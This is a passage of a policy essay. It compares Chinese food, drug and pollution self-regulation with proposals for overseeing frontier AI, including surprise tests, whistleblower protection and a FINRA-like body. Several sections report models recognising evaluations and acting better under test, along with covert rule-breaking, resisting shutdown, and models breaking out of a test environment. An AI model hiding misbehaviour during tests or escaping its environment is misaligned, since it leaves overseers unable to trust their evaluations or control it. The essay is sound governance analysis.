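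Repetition can't be the whole answer, since the campaigns van Rooij studied were repeated every year and violations still returned. Who did the checking was probably an important difference. In the earlier campaigns, local governments largely reported on their own success. The later inspectors came from Beijing, took complaints directly from residents and held almost 18,000 officials accountable in the first round. Shen and her co-authors also measured the gap between influential companies and others, which can narrow without much change in total pollution. *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China*, a later study by van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues, found that enforcement became stricter and more frequent as the central government took more control, but that this had only minor effects on pollution.

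### How much can a few cases prove?

None of the four explanations is sufficient alone, and the Chinese cases can't show how much each contributes. If each factor is either present or absent, four factors can combine in sixteen ways, more than the number of cases. The factors also tend to change together, as all four did for infant formula after 2008.

Scandals are also a biased sample. Suppose that nine out of ten failed schemes had no independent checks. This would suggest that the missing checks mattered only if successful schemes had them more often. That comparison is hard to make, because an industry whose companies kept their promises would rarely make the news. Some apparent successes may also be frauds that nobody has detected. The cooking oil industry might still look like a success if a reporter hadn't followed its trucks.

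The two foreign studies make up for some of this. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, and Duflo and her co-authors could compare factories that differed only by chance. But both studies concern pollution that instruments can measure. King and Lenox also stress that their study is a single case, even though it covers many companies. They add that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries because the public data don't exist.

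A few cases can refute a general rule much more easily than they can prove one. The Sanlu case alone disproves the assumption behind China's inspection exemptions, that large companies with good reputations can safely be trusted to check themselves. But more scandals like it would not show how often such companies betray that trust.

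## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

In the Chinese cases, safety rules worked best when an outsider could measure the harm and someone with power acted on the result. Frontier AI only partly meets those conditions. It has so few developers that a regulator could watch all of them closely, and anyone can test a model whose weights are public. But testers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, some models behave better when they recognise a test, and a catastrophe could come without smaller accidents beforehand. The most useful practice to borrow from Chinese drug regulation is probably the checking of original records, with heavy penalties for lying about them, and the least useful is the signed pledge.

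### What makes frontier AI harder to regulate

In 2008, a few sick babies in Gansu were enough to reveal the melamine contamination. The worst AI accidents may give no such warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The first model to give someone decisive help with a biological weapon could cause such a catastrophe without a smaller outbreak first.

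A regulator would also learn very little from a few years without such a disaster. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of five years without one would be 90 percent. If the risk were 0.2 percent a year, the chance would be 99 percent, so five years without a disaster couldn't show which risk was the true one.

AI agents are an exception, because they make many small mistakes. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. China's computer emergency response team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, and the AIIA told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that misbehaved. Regulators can count incidents like these and learn from them, as they do with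 food poisoning, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would help a terrorist.

Loss of control is harder to test for than melamine, which a laboratory can measure in milligrams per kilogram. To judge whether a model could escape its operators' control, testers have to look for several kinds of behaviour, such as copying itself, resisting shutdown or misleading them, and decide how much each one matters. Companies can also move a vague limit little by little. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, METR's policy director warned that abandoning yes-or-no thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk grows gradually and no single step seems large enough to justify stopping.

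Finally, a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. Food recalls are imperfect, but they remove most of a bad product. With an open model, a penalty after release can only deter the next developer. Any check meant to prevent harm has to come before release, and for some dangers before the company uses the model internally. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

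### Models that recognise a test

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models test transcripts and real conversations from 61 datasets and asked which were tests. Given a random pair with one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. The figure was 92 percent for the human comparison group and would be 50 percent for guessing.

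There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what it had done. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models thought they were being tested. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

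Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but in only 0.5 percent of tasks that it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80 percent of tests. The testers will then measure

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4 percent,

which is less than a third of the true rate.

A model that recognises tests resembles the melamine fraud in that a test can give a reassuring result despite the danger. But adulterated milk was the same in the laboratory as in the bottle, so the fraud stopped working once laboratories measured melamine directly. The model is more like a power plant that runs its scrubber only during inspections, because its behaviour changes when it is tested. A more precise measurement wouldn't help if the model still recognised that it was being tested.

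In both of the older cases, someone also cheated, by adding melamine to milk or by switching off a scrubber. An AI developer's published test results can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Punishing fraud can't solve this problem. Testers need to make their tests look more like ordinary use, monitor models after release and study the models' internal activity for signs that they have recognised a test. None of these methods is yet as dependable as a chemical test for melamine.

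### What makes it easier

Regulators have a great advantage in frontier AI because there are few companies to supervise. Concordia AI's survey of Chinese developers covered only thirteen, while China had 1,176 dairies in 2008 and about 7,000 drug manufacturers in 2018. The field is also narrowing. More than 100 models were on show at the World AI Conference in 2025, and Graylin found that the number had fallen dramatically a year later. A regulator could keep a permanent team at every frontier developer in China, as provincial regulators now do at vaccine makers. Even so, inspectors could miss serious violations, as they did in 2017 when they visited every working vaccine maker and failed to detect Changsheng's fraud.

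Open weights also make testing easier. A copy of an open model doesn't change, so a university can repeat a government's test two years later and see whether it gets the same result. By contrast, when officials searched for dirty tankers, people had already eaten most of the oil from earlier trips, so little of it was left to test. Testers can also remove an open model's safeguards to find out what it could do for a determined criminal.

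But they can't find out what the developer knew before release, or whether it had tested the model at all. Open weights may also become less common. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering restrictions on exports of advanced models. Laboratory heads told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing weights, so either they hadn't heard about the plan or it was narrower than a general ban.

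AI developers also produce the sort of records that exposed false drug trials. Training and testing leave computer logs, bills for processing time and messages between staff. A company that fakes a safety test has to make all of these records consistent.

### Six designs for stronger rules

Some Chinese researchers already want binding rules. *Frontier Safety Policies*, whose authors include scholars at Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan universities, recommends that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer maintain a safety framework. The paper fits these requirements into China's existing emergency system, which the law divides into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Since February 2025 the national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, so officials could act without creating a new category.

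The paper does not settle how to make such a rule effective. Regulators could combine the six designs below, which draw mainly on the drug, vaccine and pollution cases.

#### A self-inspection order

The cyberspace regulator could send each frontier developer a fixed list of questions about its latest model, covering which dangerous abilities it tested for, the test dates, the version tested, and the results. The developer would have perhaps 60 days to check its answers against its logs and correct its public statements before inspectors visited.

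This would take few resources, because a developer knows better than any inspector which tests it ran late or skipped. The 2015 drug data order relied on the same principle. CAICT's Hu Naying has proposed a related cycle of testing, correction and retesting for AI, although it addresses dangerous behaviour rather than false claims.

Companies have to be required to answer the questions. An order just to check what they had already published would burden only the few that publish. Regulators would also have to issue detailed criteria first, because without them an honest developer can't tell whether its tests are good enough. China's drug regulator issued its criteria late, in November 2015.

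A correction period also gives a dishonest company time to fabricate evidence, as when a tanker owner obtained a cleaning receipt the day after the newspaper story. One remedy is to make each developer deposit digital fingerprints of its logs on the first day. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. If anyone later edits the file, the code no longer matches, which reveals the change. The fingerprint can't show that the log was true to begin with.

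#### Penalties for false statements

A regulator that punishes companies for dangerous test results gives them a reason not to look for any. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability, and reporting it would delay the launch at a cost of 60 million yuan. If the developer hides the result, it has a 20 percent chance of getting caught and losing 400 million, an expected loss of 80 million, so it should report.

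Adding a 30 million yuan fine for the dangerous result itself would make hiding the result cheaper than reporting it. Reporting would cost 90 million yuan, while hiding would cost 20 percent of 430 million, or 86 million.

The heaviest penalty should be for lying, which was not the case in China's first energy-saving programme. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies a similar idea to accidents by not treating a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for real consequences for companies that hide known risks.

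If the law only requires honest reporting, a developer could truthfully report that a model is dangerous and release it anyway. Preventing this takes a separate rule about what happens after the report, such as delaying release until the developer adds safeguards. Developers could also make vague statements, such as "we conducted extensive testing", that are hard to prove false. Penalties also have to be large enough to matter. Fines go up to $1 million under California's frontier AI law and up to $3 million for repeat violations under New York's, which a leading developer could easily afford. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing its law will have effects around the world.

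#### A named executive

The AIIA's first promise already commits each company to naming someone responsible for AI safety. A stronger rule would require that person to sign the test results and ban them from the industry for knowingly signing false ones. The Changsheng case suggests that managers may fear a ban more than a fine on the company.

A signature alone achieves little, as the drug companies' pledges of truthfulness showed. A safety chief who signs may also become a scapegoat, blamed for a launch they had no power to stop. The signer should therefore have the authority to delay a release, or the chief executive should sign too. Even then, staff might protect the boss by withholding bad news, so inspectors would need to ask who received each result and when.

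In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggests a less punitive version for American developers. Safety officers would hold a licence from an outside body and belong to an industry-wide committee. An employer therefore couldn't take away an officer's professional standing for refusing to sign a misleading report.

#### Unannounced tests

Inspectors uncovered Changsheng's fraud by arriving without warning. An AI regulator could also visit a laboratory unannounced and ask to see the logs for a test the company had reported. It could also test chatbots through ordinary accounts that the company couldn't identify as the regulator's, to check whether the public gets the same safeguards as official examiners.

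A surprise inspection of an AI company also has to prevent the model from recognising that it is being tested. An unannounced examination full of artificial puzzles might catch the developer off guard, but the model could still recognise it as a test. Inspectors could instead replay anonymised tasks from real customers, though this raises privacy concerns.

Some tests can't be a complete surprise. Triolo points out that serious evaluation may require earlier versions of the model, data on its internal activity and details of its architecture. Companies need time to provide these safely and have good reason to fear leaks. Regulators could announce that in-depth examinations will happen each year without revealing in advance which model they will examine or when.

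#### Protected reporting by staff

A tip from an employee reportedly prompted the Changsheng inspection. Staff tips could be even more valuable in AI, because when a company skips a test or ignores the result, perhaps a few dozen people inside know about it and nobody outside can see it.

An informant's report should go to someone outside the company, since GSK investigated its own informant's allegations and found nothing. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A Chinese version would need to protect staff from dismissal and from accusations of leaking trade secrets. It might also need to pay rewards, since someone who informs on one of a dozen employers may never work in the field again.

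Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, but this is manageable if a tip leads only to an inspection of the records and not straight to a penalty. Winning informants' trust is a harder problem in China, because local officials who depend on a company for growth might pass an informant's name back to it. Reports should therefore go to the central government.

#### Independent evaluators

CAICT is too close to the industry ministry and the AIIA to be fully independent, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory competes with the companies it would test. An evaluator free of both conflicts would need its own budget, the right to demand models before release, and a parent body whose success doesn't depend on AI sales. Triolo describes the task as combining Shanghai's technical skills with Beijing's work on defining risks to form a trusted national evaluator. Hu also calls for independent testing before release,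 but Hu works for CAICT and may have CAICT in mind as the tester.

The Gujarat audit experiment suggests a cheaper alternative to a new agency. Several existing institutes could do the testing. A regulator would assign them at random, a central fund would pay them, and a second institute would repeat some of the work. Some shared interests would remain because all the institutes depend on the state, but an institute that expects another to check its results has less reason to be lenient.

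The main argument against independent testing is that people who have never trained a frontier model may not know how to find its most dangerous abilities, and those who have usually work for a developer. Borrowing staff from developers for limited periods would help, as long as they don't test their own employer's models.

### Three objections

#### Would Beijing put safety before growth?

*Frontier Safety Policies* cites research on why the Chinese government might not delay an AI company's launch over safety concerns. The legal scholar Zhang argues that the government's roles as AI policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator conflict. An Asia Society study concludes that the risk officials worry about most is losing control of information. Local leaders, whose superiors judge them largely on growth, have even less reason to delay a successful company's launch.

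But priorities can change quickly. Infant formula went from exempt to one of China's most tightly regulated foods within a few years of the scandal, and regulators restricted OpenClaw within months, without waiting for a disaster. After the July conference, Graylin predicted that proposals about loss of control would get little support in China and that those about criminals using AI for cyberattacks or weapons would get more. TC260's September framework suggests he was too pessimistic about loss of control, but it is only guidance, so he may still be right to doubt that binding action will follow.

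Some designs also do little to slow growth. Keeping honest records and protecting informants doesn't prevent any company from building a better model. A rule that stops a release would hold a company back, so it would test whether Beijing will accept slower growth for the sake of safety.

#### Do harsh penalties breed concealment?

The adjusted figures in China's energy-saving programme suggest that fear of punishment can discourage honest reporting. *Frontier Safety Policies* recommends "blameless" reviews after an accident, which look for causes without punishing the people involved, because staff who don't fear blame are more likely to tell the truth.

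The 2015 drug order shows that a regulator can be severe and still encourage candour, because it combined heavy penalties with a chance to withdraw unpunished. An AI regulator could hold a blameless review when a developer reports an accident promptly, and treat hiding an accident as an offence. The regulator would need to define "promptly". California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York will give 72 hours for safety incidents, and the EU code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

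This approach wouldn't work for a company that has deliberately done something unforgivable, because it can't expect leniency whatever it reports. Catching such a company takes inspectors and informants.

#### Does scarce computing power crowd out testing?

Graylin heard a complaint in Shanghai that laboratories short of chips test less. This is plausible, but most Chinese companies haven't published what testing they do, so it's unclear how much they have skipped for lack of chips.

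The chip shortage doesn't excuse every gap in safety work. Zhipu didn't need more chips to write the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and DeepSeek could publish the results of tests it has reportedly already run. The shortage may also ease. Triolo expects more Huawei systems and more access to Nvidia chips outside China by the end of 2026.

The state could also separate computing power for safety tests from computing power for training. Shanghai already gives companies vouchers for renting computing power, and a city could issue some that pay only for safety tests. A public evaluator with its own chips would be better still, because a developer couldn't divert those chips to training when a deadline approached.

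### What can a foreign government infer from a Chinese promise?

A promise alone shows mainly that a company wants good relations with the state and expects the subject to matter to regulators. It is weak evidence of what the company does in the laboratory. The state's involvement doesn't make that evidence much stronger, because no account shows Beijing punishing a developer for breaking a promise. A company that doesn't publish safety tests isn't necessarily reckless, since DeepSeek reportedly ran tests that it didn't publish.

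Foreign officials can do better by asking what would look different if the promise were false.

| What they hear | What they can check from abroad | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested its model before release | Whether a report exists | Little without the logs |
| An open model lacks a dangerous ability | The model itself, with its safeguards removed | Quite a lot, unless the model recognises the test or the testers lack skill |
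| A closed model lacks a dangerous ability | Only what the public service does | Little about the model without safeguards |
| The company delayed a launch for safety | The delay, but not the reason | Something, because delay is expensive |
| The state punished a developer for a false safety report | The published penalty | A lot about whether officials enforce the rule |

The second row means that a foreign government can already check many Chinese models without anyone's permission, and it should do so before arguing about how to interpret a pledge. It needs Chinese cooperation to check closed models and internal use.

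Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluations, along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A session on cooperation over advanced AI put forward a more modest proposal, in which China and the United States would keep their own laws but agree on shared tests, common definitions of an incident and a threshold for reporting one. The proposal was modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions while remaining rivals.

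If the two sides share tests, developers who know the questions can train models to answer them well. Each side would have to keep some tests secret and let the other verify only the method, or both would have to test the same open model and compare results. If their results differed sharply, third countries could download the model and find out who was right.

The distrust is mutual. Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and a Chinese official could reasonably doubt American companies' promises after several of them weakened their commitments to pause. The same questions about logs, delays and penalties apply to American companies.

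### The Hassabis proposal and self-regulation elsewhere

American self-regulation usually lacks the state backing that China's has. The AIIA has a ministry's support but cannot examine or punish its members, while American AI companies have mostly made promises with no regulator involved. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would combine private expertise with public authority. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

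As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the system would develop in stages:

1. The body sets scores on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whether it is American or foreign, open or closed.
2. At first, developers voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and looks for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards.
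4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the money for the AI watchdog proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown among developers, which would address the excuse that no company can risk stopping alone. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that he wanted its board to have an independent majority and hoped the watchdog would be operating before the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block unsafe models.

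#### How the plan compares with the Chinese record

Testing before release is the plan's best feature because it can find problems in time to prevent harm. Hassabis also wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them from developers. That would stop companies from training models on the questions, though a model could still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test. Thirty days is short if testers find something they don't understand, and the review covers only models that are about to be released. Thomas would also require safety tests for models that a developer uses only internally.

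Industry funding doesn't have to compromise evaluators' independence. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when they were paid from a central fund and factories couldn't choose them. Thomas suggests funding AI evaluators through a levy on companies that provide computing power, so that the evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer.

The dispute over China's raw milk standard showed that rule-writing needs more protection from industry influence. Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members, as they do by 12 to 10 on FINRA's board. Thomas also wants a government supervisor that can write a rule itself if the self-regulatory body fails to produce an adequate one. Publishing the drafts and votes would help outsiders judge whether a late change was made to improve safety or to help a member with its next launch.

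Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals, which mostly don't specify who checks compliance or what happens when a developer disputes a finding. During the voluntary stage, a company that expects to fail can choose not to submit its model. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also lacked enforcement, and it did not visibly reduce its members' emissions.

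If the self-regulatory body has real power, large developers could also use it against smaller rivals. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that expulsion from FINRA can shut a broker out of the industry, and that an AI equivalent might decide whether a company can sell its product. Appeals to the supervisor and the courts, which Thomas includes, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

#### The version without a government

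Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator. A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

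The three companies then planned their own body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Its planners hadn't set out its enforcement powers or decided whether it would test models itself. They expected Meta and many open-model developers to fall outside the first round of evaluations.

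This is weaker than what Hassabis proposed in the respect that mattered most in the Chinese cases, because a company that disliked a finding could leave and would not then face a regulator. The new body could still improve test methods and make companies' reports easier to compare, which the AIIA has also tried to do. Certifying auditors could be a real advance if the body assigned them instead of letting developers choose. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, Steele (2026) similarly concludes from American finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

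The EU offers a workable middle course. Companies help to work out the details of a voluntary code of practice, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the riskiest general-purpose models. Developers that don't sign, or that later leave the code, must still meet those requirements and show in another way that they do.

Thomas suggests that US federal agencies buy AI only from developers that follow standards approved by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The United States could do this before Congress passes any legislation. China could attach a similar condition to government purchases, which already give companies a reason to get CAICT's certificates. In both countries, the condition would be useful only if developers could fail the test and lose sales as a result.
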